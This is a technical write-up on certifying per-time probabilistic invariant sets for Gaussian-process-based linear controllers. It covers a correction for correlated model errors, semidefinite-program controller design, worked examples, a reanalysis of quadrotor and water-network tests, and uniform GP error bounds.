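The repair affects only one number in the conditions that Griffioen and colleagues use to certify an ellipsoid. Let M ⪰ N mean that M − N is positive semidefinite. Their conditions are

ηS ⪰ ĀSĀᵀ

S ⪰ (2/(1−√η)²)·(φI + (n/(1−p))(K̄ + Q))

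The first condition implies ‖Āx‖ ≤ √η·‖x‖. The second makes the ellipsoid large enough that the bounded term and the substitute for the random term together move the state by at most 1 − √η in the S⁻¹-norm. The factor of 2 appears because the squared length of a sum of two vectors is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths.

If a 4 replaces the 2, the second condition limits the terms separately. Write t for 1 − √η. The part with φ implies b ≤ t/2. The part with K̄ + Q implies that the trace of S⁻¹(K̄ + Q), which serves as c², is at most (1−p)t²/4. The exit probability is then at most

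((1−p)t²/4)/(t − t/2)² = 1 − p

Chebyshev's factor n disappears because the trace adds up n directions, each of which contributes at most (1−p)t²/(4n).

For existing designs that use a factor of 2, the same calculation gives an exit probability of at most 5.8(1−p), so a set certified at p = 0.99 still has a guarantee of at least 0.94. These are worst-case bounds, and using the actual values of b and c in the formula can improve them. If the correction is zero, the original condition limits the exit probability to (1−p)/2. A factor of 2 is always enough when the state has only one coordinate. The factor of 4 may be unnecessary in other cases too, since the calculation shows only that it is sufficient.

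For a new design with a 4, the ellipsoid must be √2 times as wide if everything else stays the same. If the wider ellipsoid doesn't fit in the safe set, the designer has to accept a lower p. When φ is negligible, the guaranteed exit probability doubles.

### What the repair still assumes

The bound c² assumes that the model error's variance is at most its prior variance at the states the robot visits. This is true at a state fixed in advance, but the unknown function also determines where the robot goes, so the visited states are a biased sample.

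Suppose a scalar system without noise or data follows x(k+1) = 0.95x(k) + g(x(k)), where the model error g has prior variance 1 and a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1. At x = 40, the controller pulls the state back by 2. If g(40) is close to 2, it cancels the pull, so the state hardly moves and the next error is almost the same. If g(40) is far from 2, the state moves far enough that the next error is nearly independent of g(40). Errors near 2 are therefore overrepresented at the next step, which raises the mean square of the error there from 1 to 1.17.

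The effect disappears when the length scales are very long, as in the quadrotor models, because the error is then practically the same at every state and it does not matter which states the robot visits. The slack between the prior variances in K̄ and the posterior variances also provides some protection. A general proof would need a bound on the error at all states at once. The bound also relies on the earlier assumption that errors in different coordinates are uncorrelated, since a correlation can increase the mean of ‖v‖² when S has off-diagonal entries.

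Both the original proof and the repair also follow trajectories outside the ellipsoid and assume that u = Lx still applies there. But the design guarantees that this input is within the motors' limits only inside the ellipsoid. Outside it, the input may exceed those limits, and the state may then return more slowly than the model predicts, or not at all.

### Correlation bounds

Fiacchini and Alamo instead keep the covariance recursion and enlarge its noise term. They consider linear systems x(k+1) = Ax(k) + w(k) whose disturbances w(k) may be correlated over time. They point out that such correlation is to be expected when w contains the errors of a linear model of a nonlinear system.

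Let z(k) be the part of the state that the disturbances have produced, so z(0) = 0 and z(k+1) = Az(k) + w(k). A matrix Γ is a *correlation bound* if at every step

Γ ⪰ A·E[z(k)w(k)ᵀ] + E[w(k)z(k)ᵀ]·Aᵀ + E[w(k)w(k)ᵀ]

where E[·] denotes the mean. The first two terms on the right are what the ordinary recursion omits. With Γ in place of the covariance of w, the induction works as before. If a set is robust invariant for disturbances in E(0, nΓ/(1−p)), it is per-time invariant with probability p.

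Computing Γ requires only a bound on the mean square of the disturbance and a bound on its correlation between two steps, which may decay with the time between them. When the correlation fades quickly, Γ is only slightly larger than the bound on the disturbance's own covariance. In their numerical example, it is about 15% larger. They tested five ellipsoids, with permitted exit probabilities from 10% to 50%, on 1,000 trajectories each, all starting on the boundary. At each of the 100 steps, the share of trajectories outside each ellipsoid was below its permitted level.

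The correlation bound enlarges the invariant set much more when the disturbance is constant. In the scalar system with A = 0.95, the formula makes Γ 39 times the variance of the disturbance, which is also the exact value. In the constant-offset example, θ contributes 39 to Γ and the independent noise w contributes 1, so Γ = 40. The invariant interval for p = 0.95 is then ±√(40/0.05)/0.05 = ±566, while the repair gives ±126. The first interval is wider because it accounts for persistence twice, once in Γ and again when the robust set assumes the worst disturbance at every step.

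Fiacchini and Alamo also tested a constant disturbance in their 2020 preprint and again found every exit frequency below its permitted level. But the formula used in that test subtracts the squared radii of two ellipsoids when it should subtract the radii, so the permitted levels do not follow from the proof. The journal version omits both the formula and the test.

In one dimension, the repair never requires a larger interval than the correlation bound, but with several coordinates it can, because it uses a single rate η for all directions and one slowly contracting direction makes the whole bound worse. When the errors are nearly uncorrelated and the directions contract at very different rates, the correlation bound can certify a set for which the repair gives no useful probability.

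## Designing the controller by semidefinite programming

The matrix conditions for per-time invariance test an ellipsoid for a given controller. Griffioen and colleagues also use them to design the controller, by searching for the gain matrix L and the ellipsoid E(0, S) that together give the highest certified probability p. Once the limits on the state and the input are included, a change of variables turns the search into a series of semidefinite programs.

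### Four conditions on the gain and the ellipsoid

The first two conditions are the ones that certify an ellipsoid for a given gain, with Ā = A + BL.

The contraction condition confines the image of the ellipsoid under Ā to a copy scaled by √η:

ηS ⪰ ĀSĀᵀ

This leaves the fraction 1 − √η of the width for everything else.

The disturbance condition makes the correction and the bounded substitute for model error and noise fit into it:

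S ⪰ (2/(1−√η)²)·(φI + (n/(1−p))(K̄ + Q))

If the state has several coordinates, the correction for correlated errors replaces the 2 with a 4, but the program keeps the same form.

The other two conditions, for the state and input limits, use the ellipsoid's *support function*, √(rᵀSr), which is the largest value of rᵀx over E(0, S). A state limit βᵢᵀx ≤ 1 becomes βᵢᵀSβᵢ ≤ 1. An input limit ζᵢᵀu ≤ 1 is also a limit on the state, because ζᵢᵀu = (Lᵀζᵢ)ᵀx, so it becomes ζᵢᵀLSLᵀζᵢ ≤ 1. These expressions are quadratic in βᵢ and ζᵢ, so opposite limits such as p₁ ≤ 5 and p₁ ≥ −5 give the same condition, and the planar quadrotor's twelve inequalities reduce to six.

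The limits on state and input keep S small. The disturbance condition requires S to be large, and larger still as p rises. The best certified p is the highest value for which some S meets both requirements.

### Making the joint search convex

If L, η and p are fixed, all four conditions are linear in S. If L is unknown, they contain products such as LSLᵀ, and the set of acceptable pairs (L, S) is no longer convex. For example, with a single state coordinate, the input limit |u| ≤ 1 requires L²S ≤ 1. The pairs (−0.2, 25) and (−1, 1) both satisfy this, but their midpoint, (−0.6, 13), violates it because L²S is 4.68.

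Searching for S and the product M = LS instead solves this problem. The two acceptable pairs then have M = −5 and M = −1, and the input limit becomes M²/S ≤ 1. At the new halfway point, M = −3 and S = 13, so M²/S is 0.69 and the limit holds. The gain there is L = −3/13 = −0.23 rather than −0.6.

In several dimensions, M²/S turns into an expression with S⁻¹ in the middle. A *Schur complement* makes such expressions linear. If S is positive definite, the block matrix

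[ S  Yᵀ ]
[ Y  D ]

is positive semidefinite exactly when D − YS⁻¹Yᵀ is. To see why, take the quadratic form aᵀSa + 2bᵀYa + bᵀDb and minimize it over a. The minimum is at a = −S⁻¹Yᵀb, and its value is bᵀ(D − YS⁻¹Yᵀ)b.

With Y = AS + BM, which equals ĀS, the term YS⁻¹Yᵀ is ĀSĀᵀ. The contraction condition therefore becomes

[ S     (AS + BM)ᵀ ]
[ AS + BM     ηS ]  ⪰ 0

and each input limit becomes

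[ S     Mᵀζᵢ ]
[ ζᵢᵀM     1 ]  ⪰ 0

Both matrices are linear in S and M, as are the disturbance condition and the state limits. The rewritten conditions are equivalent to the original ones because S is invertible, so each pair (S, M) corresponds to exactly one gain, L = MS⁻¹.

The substitution predates its use with Gaussian processes. *Path Planning using Positive Invariant Sets* (Danielson, Weiss and colleagues, 2017) applied it to linear systems without disturbances, where any contraction is enough and S has no lower bound. The GP model adds the disturbance condition.

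### The algorithm

Two unknowns remain outside the program. The rate η multiplies S, and both η and p appear in the factor in front of the disturbance terms. Griffioen and colleagues fix both and solve the program many times:

1. Keep a lower end for p, initially 0, and an upper end, initially 1. Try a value between them.
2. For each η on a grid between 0 and 1, maximize log det S subject to the four conditions.
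3. If some η gives a solution, make this p the new lower end. Otherwise make it the new upper end.
4. Try the midpoint next, and stop when the two ends are close enough. Compute L = MS⁻¹ from the last solution.

(The printed algorithm sets the next p to half the difference between the ends, evidently a misprint for half their sum.)

The volume of E(0, S) is proportional to the square root of det S, so step 2 finds the largest set of starting states for the given p and η. The logarithm makes the objective concave. Bisection works because lowering p only relaxes the disturbance condition. Locating p to within 0.0001 takes 14 rounds. Each round solves one program per grid value of η, and these programs can run in parallel. A coarse grid may miss the best η, but the certificate is still valid because any solution satisfies all the conditions at its own η.

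A designer can skip the bisection. For fixed η, the disturbance condition is linear in q = 1/(1−p), so the designer can treat q as another unknown and maximize it directly. Solving one program per value of η then gives the best p, and solving one more gives the largest ellipsoid for that p.

Griffioen et al. (2023) also search over a grid, because their matrix inequality contains a product of two unknowns. But they take the controller as given and look for the smallest ellipsoid instead of the largest. A smaller ellipsoid describes more precisely where the robot will be but covers fewer starting states.

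### A worked example with one coordinate

Take the kernel, noise and residuals of the two-point model, but let the linear guess be 1.1x + u, so that without control the state moves away from zero. Then κ = 0.04, σ² = 0.01 and φ = 0.049. The safe set is |x| ≤ 5 and the input limit is |u| ≤ ū. The conditions are

(1.1 + L)² ≤ η
S ≥ (2/(1−√η)²)·(0.049 + 0.05/(1−p))
S ≤ 25
L²S ≤ ū²

Letting η approach zero gives the highest p. L then approaches −1.1, and the controller cancels the whole linear part in one step. With this L, the input limit allows S = ū²/1.21, up to the cap of 25.

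| Input limit ū | Best p | S | Certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.863 | 0.83 | ±0.91 |
| 2 | 0.969 | 3.3 | ±1.82 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 13.2 | ±3.64 |
| 5.5 or more | 0.996 | 25 | ±5 |

Reducing the motor's input limit ū from 4 to 1 raises the permitted exit probability from 0.8% to 13.7%. S grows with the square of ū, and Chebyshev's inequality makes the permitted exit probability roughly proportional to 1/S, so halving ū roughly quadruples that probability. If ū is below about 0.49, the program has no solution even for p = 0.

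The highest p is not always the best choice. Let r = √S be the half-width of the interval, and let D be the square root of 2(0.049 + 0.05/(1−p)). If the input limit and the disturbance condition both hold with equality, then r(1.1 − √η) = ū and r(1 − √η) = D. Subtracting one from the other gives

r = 10(ū − D)

as long as r is between D and 5. With ū = 1, lowering p from 0.863 to 0.8 widens the interval from ±0.91 to ±2.26. With ū = 4, lowering p from 0.9924 to 0.9918 is enough to certify the whole safe set, with the milder gain L = −0.8. Because the algorithm maximizes p first, it gives up more than a quarter of the interval for the last 0.0006 of probability. A designer can avoid this by running the program once more at a slightly lower p.

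The certified probabilities are far below the actual ones. With L = −1.1, the linear part vanishes, leaving only the correction, the model error and the noise in the next state. From any starting state, the next state is Gaussian, with a mean of magnitude at most 0.125 and a variance of at most 0.05. Under the tightest limit in the table, the state is therefore within ±0.91 after one step with a probability above 0.999, while the certified probability is 0.863.

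Part of this slack is easy to recover. The factor of 2 is the right price only when the correction and the random part are equally large. Instead, a designer can reserve a share α of the available width for the correction and leave the rest to the random part, which replaces the disturbance condition by two:

S ⪰ φI/(α²(1−√η)²)
S ⪰ n(K̄ + Q)/((1−p)(1−α)²(1−√η)²)

None of the papers contains this variant, but it follows from the repair for correlated errors. With this variant, the repair's formula gives an exit probability of at most 1−p for any number of coordinates. Setting α = 1/2 produces a factor of 4 in each condition. In the example, the best α raises p from 0.863 to 0.894 for ū = 1, and from 0.9924 to 0.9957 for ū = 4. Finding the best α requires a grid over α as well as η.

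### What linear feedback and a centred ellipsoid leave out

In one dimension, if the disturbance has magnitude at most D, linear feedback can keep as large an interval invariant as any other controller. From the edge r of an interval, even full input leads to 1.1r − ū + D in the worst case, and this must not exceed r. So r ≤ 10(ū − D) for every controller, and linear feedback attains this bound.

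The restrictions to ellipsoids centered at the origin and to linear feedback matter in higher dimensions. The largest ellipsoid in a rectangular box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 31% in four and 0.03% in twelve. Linear feedback shrinks the certified set further because it uses the full input only where the ellipsoid touches the input limit. Everywhere else it brakes more gently, even in states from which only full braking would avoid the wall. The ellipsoid is also symmetric about the origin, so if a position may range from −5 to 1, the certified set covers at most −1 to 1. Because of these restrictions, a safe controller may exist even when the program has no solution.

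Danielson and colleagues overcome the restriction to a single centred set by using many ellipsoids. They place a local controller with its own ellipsoid at each point of a grid of target positions. One controller may hand over to another if its own target lies inside the other's ellipsoid, and a graph search finds a chain of such steps to the destination. The method also handles obstacles. In their example, a spacecraft has to dock behind a square piece of debris, and they cover the free space around it with four overlapping convex regions.

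A standard linear controller flew through the debris and exceeded the thrust limits, while the chains of local controllers did neither. Danielson and colleagues compared gains designed by semidefinite programming with a single fixed gain whose ellipsoid they scaled to fit. The designed gains gave larger ellipsoids, more connections between them and a path whose cost function value was about a fifth as large, but they took 48 seconds to compute instead of 0.36.

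They note that robust invariant sets would extend the method to bounded disturbances. With a GP model, however, each ellipsoid would need a minimum size to satisfy the disturbance condition. In the scalar example, a certificate with p = 0.99 requires a half-width of at least 3.2, whatever the controller. No chain with that p could therefore pass through a gap narrower than 6.4.

### More data do not raise the certified probability

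The 2023 paper leaves open how much the invariant set contracts as more training data arrive. For the 2024 program, if the hyperparameters and the linear guess stay fixed, the answer is that data never help. The recorded transitions then enter the conditions only through φ, and the proof takes two lines:

1. A new transition at z with residual r′ increases rᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹r by (r′ − μ̂(z))²/(ξ(z) + σ²), which is never negative, so φ cannot fall.
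2. A larger φ only tightens the disturbance condition, so every solution for the larger φ also solves the program for the smaller one, and the best p cannot rise.

The increment in the first line comes from factoring the joint density of the residuals into the density of the old ones times the density of the new one given the old ones, and comparing exponents.

In the example with ū = 1, a third transition that starts at 0 with residual 0.15 lowers the certified probability from 0.863 to 0.860, even though it reduces the posterior variance. If the residuals follow the model, φ grows by 0.04 per transition on average. At that rate, the program has no solution at any p after about nine transitions for ū = 1, or about 164 for ū = 4. The certified probability is highest with no transitions, when φ is zero and p is 0.879 for ū = 1.

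The designer can avoid growth in φ by searching for the actual maximum of μ̂, which is a known function. In the example, this maximum is 0.125, compared with the bound of 0.222, and using it raises p from 0.863 to 0.874. The prior variance is harder to replace, because the invariance proof also covers trajectories that have left the ellipsoid, and far from the data the posterior variance returns to its prior value of 0.04. At the edge of the interval ±0.91 farther from the data, it is 0.025. Griffioen and colleagues list computing the covariance online as future work.

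Data do help if the designer refits the linear guess, because A, B, K̄ and Q then change as well. Suppose the designer refits only the coefficient of x to the original two transitions by maximum likelihood. The coefficient falls from 1.1 to 0.93, and φ falls from 0.049 to 0.018. In the new model, the state returns to zero without control, so weak feedback is enough. For ū = 1, the program now returns L = −0.2 and certifies the whole safe set with p = 0.945.

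This improvement is not trustworthy, because the program treats the fitted coefficient as exact although its standard error is 0.20. That error implies an 8% chance that the true coefficient is above 1.2, where the gain −0.2 no longer pulls the state back. This chance is higher than the 5.5% exit probability that the certificate permits. With hundreds of transitions the standard error is much smaller, and flight data benefit the quadrotor models through refitting, since their linear parts contain nearly everything that the fit captured. Even then, p does not include the uncertainty of A and B.

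### Designs in which data enter the guarantee

von Rohr, Neumann-Brosig and Trimpe (2021), in *Probabilistic Robust Linear Quadratic Regulators with Gaussian Processes*, include exactly this uncertainty. They differentiate the GP at an operating point, which gives a Gaussian distribution over the entries of A and B. From this distribution they sample many possible systems and use LMIs to find one gain that stabilizes all of them. They then adjust the gain to lower the average cost, and test it on fresh samples. More data near the operating point narrow the distribution, so the samples become more alike and the gain has less to guard against.

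The design truncates the distribution to a credible region because, for any gain, the full Gaussian distribution includes some systems that the gain does not stabilize. The guarantee covers the stability of the linearized system but does not include a safe set or input limits.

The test on fresh samples also needs more samples than the paper states. Von Rohr and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the gap between an observed frequency and the true probability. Keeping this gap within ε with confidence 1 − δ requires ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples, but their formula has ε in place of ε². With ε and δ both set to 0.01, the correct number is 23,026 instead of 231. Checking one sample takes only an eigenvalue computation, so the correction adds little computing time.

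Other methods do without the model and use LMIs to compute the gain directly from recorded states and inputs. According to the survey by Schoellig and colleagues, these methods assume a linear system or known basis functions, and they need data varied enough to satisfy a rank condition. Given a bound on the noise, they ensure robust stability. GP models, by contrast, appear in the survey mainly with predictive control and with Lyapunov functions, which measure a state's distance from the target so that the controller can steadily reduce it. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) takes the Lyapunov approach. It includes the GP's uncertainty bounds in the condition that the function must satisfy, so the certified set expands as the variance shrinks.

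### Comparison with gridding

Methods that divide the state space into cells avoid most of the geometric restrictions. They allow sets of any shape and nonlinear controllers, and they bound the probability for a whole trajectory. They can also handle tasks such as reaching a target while avoiding obstacles. However, the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates.

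The usual tool is an *interval Markov decision process*, which stores lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell under each input. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) describes memory as arguably the main bottleneck, because the number of bounds grows with the square of the number of cells. The running time Gao and colleagues give for their invariant sets also grows with this square, multiplied by the numbers of time steps and inputs. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) reports that such models can have hundreds of millions of transitions. It reduces the models' size by merging cells with similar success probabilities at each time step, which works only for tasks of limited length.

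Coarse grids save memory but weaken the guarantee. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) tested this on simple vehicle models that had to reach a target and avoid obstacles. For a model with two coordinates and about 900 cells, the interval method guaranteed success with an average probability of 0.645, although the controller succeeded in 99.6% of simulations. With about 5,600 cells, the guarantee rose to 0.957, but computing the controller took 17 minutes instead of 37 seconds. For a model with three coordinates and 27,000 cells, the guarantee was 0.048, although 87% of simulations succeeded.

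Gracia and Lahijanian's alternative bounds the probability of reaching groups of cells instead of single cells, and assumes the worst cell within each group. It raised the guarantee for three coordinates from 0.048 to 0.411, and to 0.605 when they also divided the disturbance more finely.

Mathiesen and colleagues save memory by storing separate bounds for each coordinate. In the planar quadrotor's grid of 313,600 cells, each cell needs only 96 pairs of bounds per input, one for each position and velocity interval. This reduces the total from 98 billion pairs to 30 million. On systems with six and seven coordinates, they guaranteed success with a probability above 0.95, where existing methods returned trivial bounds. But the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The method also requires random effects to be independent across coordinates, which an unmodelled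 acceleration violates.

The semidefinite program grows much more slowly than a grid as the number of state coordinates increases. For the planar quadrotor it has 18 unknowns, ten in S and eight in M. A full quadrotor model with twelve state coordinates and four inputs would have 126 unknowns, while a grid with only ten cells per coordinate would have a trillion cells.

Grids also bring back the independence assumption for GP models. *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (2023) uses a grid because predicting a GP over several steps is intractable, even for a fixed horizon. It computes only one-step transition bounds and chains them together, which introduces an error that a finer grid does not correct. The ellipsoid conditions, with the repair, do allow for an error that persists.

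## Tests on a water network and a quadrotor

Griffioen and colleagues tested their certificates on a simulated water network in 2023 and on a simulated and a real quadrotor in 2024. In every test, the state stayed inside the certified set more often than the guarantee required.

### Three tanks on a wine estate

The water network supplies a four-hectare wine estate in the south of England. Its state is the difference between the desired and actual water levels in each of three tanks, and its inputs are the valve openings. Griffioen and colleagues linearized the network at a level of 3 m, fitted the GPs to a recorded trajectory, and updated the valves once per second. They drew 1,000 samples from the fitted model and ran each for 1,000 seconds, starting with every tank 2 m away from its desired level. Across these runs, the state spent 99.9827% of the time inside the set certified at p = 0.5.

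The construction of the set explains most of the gap between 50% and 99.98%. The controller has eigenvalues of 0.001, so it removes almost all of the deviation at each step, and the size of the set depends almost entirely on the disturbances. For three coordinates and p = 0.5, Chebyshev's factor is 6. The 2023 method triples it because it combines the correction, the model error and the noise in a single disturbance vector. If the process noise dominates, the ellipsoid then has the shape matrix 18Q, although 2.4Q would be enough to contain a Gaussian state half of the time. The larger ellipsoid contains a Gaussian state with probability 99.96%, which is close to the observed value.

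The samples came from the same GPs that produced the certificate, so the test could not show whether those GPs describe the real network. A persistent model error also has no time to build up under such a strong controller. In the constant-offset system, persistence multiplies the long-run variance by only 1.002 when a = 0.001, compared with 39 when a = 0.95. The result also does not justify the 2023 paper's flawed bound on the correction, because with this much slack, even a set smaller than the theory requires would pass.

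### A million simulated flights

Griffioen and colleagues simulated the quadrotor with a detailed model in Simulink, a program for simulating dynamic systems. They fitted the GPs to 550 data points from one simulated trajectory lasting 55 seconds. Solving the semidefinite program gave a controller and an ellipsoid with p = 0.9997 and η = 0.9251.

The ellipsoid reaches 4.9 m and 5.0 m from the origin in the two positions, so it touches the ±5 m walls in one of them. In the velocities it reaches only 3.1 and 3.6 m/s, although the limit is 7 m/s. It covers about 4% of the safe set's volume. The input limits are one reason it is not larger, since the commanded acceleration on each axis reaches its 5 m/s² limit somewhere on the boundary.

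Griffioen and colleagues drew a million random starting states from the ellipsoid and simulated each for 500 steps, or 50 seconds. The union bound extends the guarantee from each time step to the whole period, with probability at least 1 − 500·0.0003 = 0.85.

| Event | Guaranteed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ellipsoid at a given step | 99.97% | 100% |
| Inside the ellipsoid at all 500 steps | 85% | 99.99% |
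| Inside the safe set at all 500 steps | 85% | 100% |

The 85% guarantee depends on the theorem's assumption that the model error has mean zero given the current state. Correcting for correlated errors multiplies the permitted exit probability by up to 5.8, which lowers the guarantee for 500 steps to 13% in the worst case.

Chebyshev's inequality and the union bound account for part of the gap between these guarantees and the observed frequencies. Robust invariance contributes the most, because it guards against disturbances that push the same way at every step, while independent noise mostly cancels out. Even if the printed noise values are variances, which is the less favourable reading, the state's typical distance from the origin under independent disturbances of the modelled size would be only 4% of the distance to the boundary.

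About 100 of the million trajectories left the ellipsoid at some point. Under the fitted linear model, each step shortens the distance to the origin by 3.8% in the S⁻¹-norm. To push a state at the edge out of the ellipsoid, a disturbance must undo this whole movement. For Gaussian noise of the reported size, this takes almost five standard deviations even in the most sensitive direction, so a million random starts should produce less than one exit. The simulator therefore probably differs from the fitted model in a way that the noise term does not capture. One possible cause is the vehicle's tilt angle, which the four-number state does not include.

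The simulation is also a limited test of the certified probability. The certified p covers both random noise and uncertainty about f, but all million runs used the same simulator and therefore the same f, so they tested many starting states with a single draw of the model error. Testing the part of p that covers uncertainty about f would need many simulators with different masses, drag coefficients and motors, each with its own training data and certificate.

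### One real flight

The real quadrotor flew in a smaller space, with walls at ±2.5 m and an acceleration limit of 7 m/s². Griffioen and colleagues fitted the GPs to 436 data points from one trajectory and obtained a certificate with p = 0.9736. The ellipsoid touches the walls in both position coordinates and covers about 5% of the safe set. During the test, a ground computer ran the controller and sent the desired accelerations to the quadrotor.

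The test was a single 50-second flight. The quadrotor followed a series of set points, some outside the ellipsoid, with the certified controller as a backup. It stayed inside the ellipsoid and within every limit on position, velocity and acceleration throughout.

The flight showed that the method runs on real hardware and produces usable gains, but it gave almost no evidence about whether the probability guarantee holds. With p = 0.9736, the per-time guarantee allows an average of 13 of the 500 steps to be outside the set. The union bound gives no guarantee beyond 37 steps, which is less than four seconds of flight.

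One success is also weak evidence, because at 95% confidence it rules out only success probabilities below 5%. Showing at the same confidence that the quadrotor is inside the ellipsoid at a chosen instant with a probability of at least 0.9736 would take 112 independent flights without a failure. For the simulated quadrotor's p = 0.9997, it would take about 10,000. The 500 instants of one flight cannot replace independent flights, because neighbouring states are almost the same and all the instants share the same model error.

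The theorem also does not cover the control scheme used in the flight test. It assumes the input u = Lx at every step, but in the test another controller pursued the set points and the certified controller was only the backup. The guarantee applies from the handover to the backup, and only if the state is still inside the ellipsoid at that point. Set points outside the ellipsoid draw the vehicle towards the edge, where a handover is riskiest, and each new handover adds to the risk.

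If the backup takes over ten times, for one step each time, the certificate limits the total probability of an exit at those ten steps to 26%, but it gives no bound for the steps that the other controller flies. A guarantee for the combination requires a switching rule that accounts for the next disturbance, which is the subject of work on safety filters.

### Do the printed values satisfy the conditions?

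The 2024 paper prints the matrices A, B, L and S, so a reader can check both certificates. None of the papers includes the check below. The contraction condition and the state and input limits hold for both quadrotors, up to rounding, but the disturbance condition does not hold if the printed values are interpreted as the paper's definitions imply.

For the simulated quadrotor, that condition is

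S ⪰ 1,372·(φI + 13,333·(K̄ + Q))

where 1,372 is 2/(1 − √η)² and 13,333 is n/(1 − p). The paper gives the noise variance of the first velocity as 0.000257. Multiplied by both factors, this is about 4,700, but the corresponding diagonal entry of S is 9.5. The ellipsoid would have to be more than 20 times as wide in that direction, well outside the safe set.

One possible explanation is that the printed values are standard deviations that nobody squared. Griffioen and colleagues fitted the GPs with the MATLAB function fitrgp. MathWorks' *RegressionGP*, which documents the object this function returns, describes its noise value as an estimated standard deviation. The kernel parameter is also a standard deviation. MathWorks' *Kernel (Covariance) Function Options* defines the squared exponential kernel with the factor σ_f², where σ_f is the signal standard deviation, but the kernel in the 2024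 paper has an unsquared σᵢ in that place. An example in MathWorks' *fitrgp* reads both numbers directly from the fitted model, so it would be easy to copy them without squaring. With squared values, the noise in the first velocity requires an entry of 1.2 instead of 4,700.

The remaining unknown is φ, the bound on the squared correction, which the paper does not report. It can be inferred if the fit reached a maximum of the marginal likelihood with κ and σ² both free. Write M for K + σ²I. Multiplying κ and σ² by a common factor s changes the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, to

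−rᵀM⁻¹r/(2s) − (N/2) log s

At the maximum, s = 1 must be the best choice, which requires rᵀM⁻¹r = N, so φ = N(κ₁ + … + κₙ). A lower limit on σ² in the software, or a fit that stopped early, could make φ smaller.

The table gives the largest diagonal entry that each term contributes to the right-hand side of the disturbance condition. For the real quadrotor, the two factors are 232 and 152.

| Quadrotor and reading | Process noise | Model error | Correction |
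|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, variances | 4,800 | 240 | 37 |
| Simulated, standard deviations | 1.3 | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| Real, variances | 5.9 | 220 | 1,100 |
| Real, standard deviations | 0.001 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

The smallest eigenvalue of S is 4.4 for the simulated quadrotor and 2.9 for the real one. If the values are standard deviations, the simulated quadrotor passes too easily, because the same controller and ellipsoid would satisfy the conditions up to about p = 0.9999, and the algorithm is supposed to return the highest p it can find. The real quadrotor passes only if φ is at most about half the inferred value, because the correction term alone exceeds 2.9.

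This reading also implies very little noise in the real flight data, about 0.02 mm in the first position and 0.1 mm/s in the first velocity. If the same numbers are variances, the noise is about 5 mm and 11 mm/s, which is more plausible for a small aircraft. Perhaps the noise values are variances and only the kernel values are standard deviations, but then neither certificate passes.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the controllers may be safe even if it fails. Under the mixed reading, the repair for correlated errors still gives a per-time probability of at least 0.92 for the simulated quadrotor, much lower than the printed 0.9997, and at least 0.99 for the real one, somewhat higher than 0.9736. Both bounds assume that the actual corrections are about as small as their prior standard deviations, which is plausible because the corrections are nearly constant offsets.

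The training data or the code would show which reading is correct. Griffioen and colleagues link to a video of the flight but not to any code. As of December 2026, the 2024 paper appears to have no journal version and no independent replication of its tests.

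## Error bounds that hold for the whole function

The certificate of Griffioen and colleagues limits the risk at each time step separately, so it promises less the longer a flight lasts. A *uniform error bound* avoids this loss by limiting the gap between the true function and the GP estimate at all points at once. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(x) − μ̂(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for every x in the allowed region

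Here g is the true departure from the linear guess in one coordinate, and x is the state together with the input. The posterior standard deviation σ(x) is the square root of ξ(x), while σ without an argument is still the standard deviation of the noise. The factor β is a number the designer computes.

If the inequality is true, the model error has a known maximum size at every state. The designer adds the maximum size of the process noise and looks for a robust invariant set. A robot that starts in this set stays there forever, regardless of how its errors at successive steps are related, so the proof doesn't need the independence assumption. The unknown function also influences which states the robot visits. The repair for correlated errors didn't address the resulting bias, but this bound does because it holds at every state. The argument fails only if the inequality is false. The probability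 of this is at most δ, or nδ for n coordinates with one bound each, and it doesn't accumulate over steps.

No bounded set is safe forever under Gaussian noise, so the process noise must be limited. For a flight of known length, the designer can truncate the Gaussian. Over the 6,000 steps of a ten-minute flight, four-dimensional noise stays within 5.4 standard deviations at every step with probability 0.95. This bound is a small fraction of the one from the per-time approach, which used Chebyshev's inequality.

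### A fixed function or a random one

The meaning of the probability 1 − δ depends on what is random. In the *frequentist* version, g is a fixed function, and only the noise in the training data is random. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, consider this the natural setting for safety problems, where there is a single unknown truth. This version assumes that the RKHS norm of g, a measure of how large and rough the function is, does not exceed a known number B. In the *Bayesian* version, g is a random draw from the GP prior, as in a GPSSM, and 1 − δ is an average over the functions that the prior allows.

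Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, derive a Bayesian bound in two steps. They first lay a grid of M points over the region. At each grid point the error is Gaussian, so it exceeds β standard deviations with probability at most e^(−β²/2). The total risk over the grid is at most M times this number, which equals δ when

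β = √(2 ln(M/δ))

Between grid points, the error bound relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can change per unit of distance. This adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the grid gets finer. If no Lipschitz constant for g is known from physics, one can be computed from the Gaussian process prior, which slightly increases the risk that the bound fails.

The grid can be extremely fine, because β depends on M only through its logarithm and the bound doesn't require evaluating the GP at the grid points. For the simulated quadrotor, whose states and inputs form a six-dimensional region, about 10¹⁹ grid points are enough to put every point in the region within 0.01 of one of them. With this grid, β = 10.1 makes the bound hold for all four coordinates together with probability 0.99. A grid ten times finer raises β only to 11.4.

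Scampicchio and colleagues note that a function drawn from a GP lies outside the RKHS of its kernel with probability one. So if the Bayesian premise holds, meaning that the prior of a GPSSM is literally true, the frequentist premise is almost surely false.

### The standard frequentist factor

A widely used frequentist bound goes back to the doctoral thesis of Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, give its factor in a form equivalent to

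β = B + (R/σ)·√(2 ln(1/δ) + ln det(I + K/σ²))

- B is the upper bound on the RKHS norm of g. It accounts for what the data have not revealed.
- R measures the strength of the noise in the data. For Gaussian noise it is the standard deviation, so R/σ is 1 if the fit has the right noise level.
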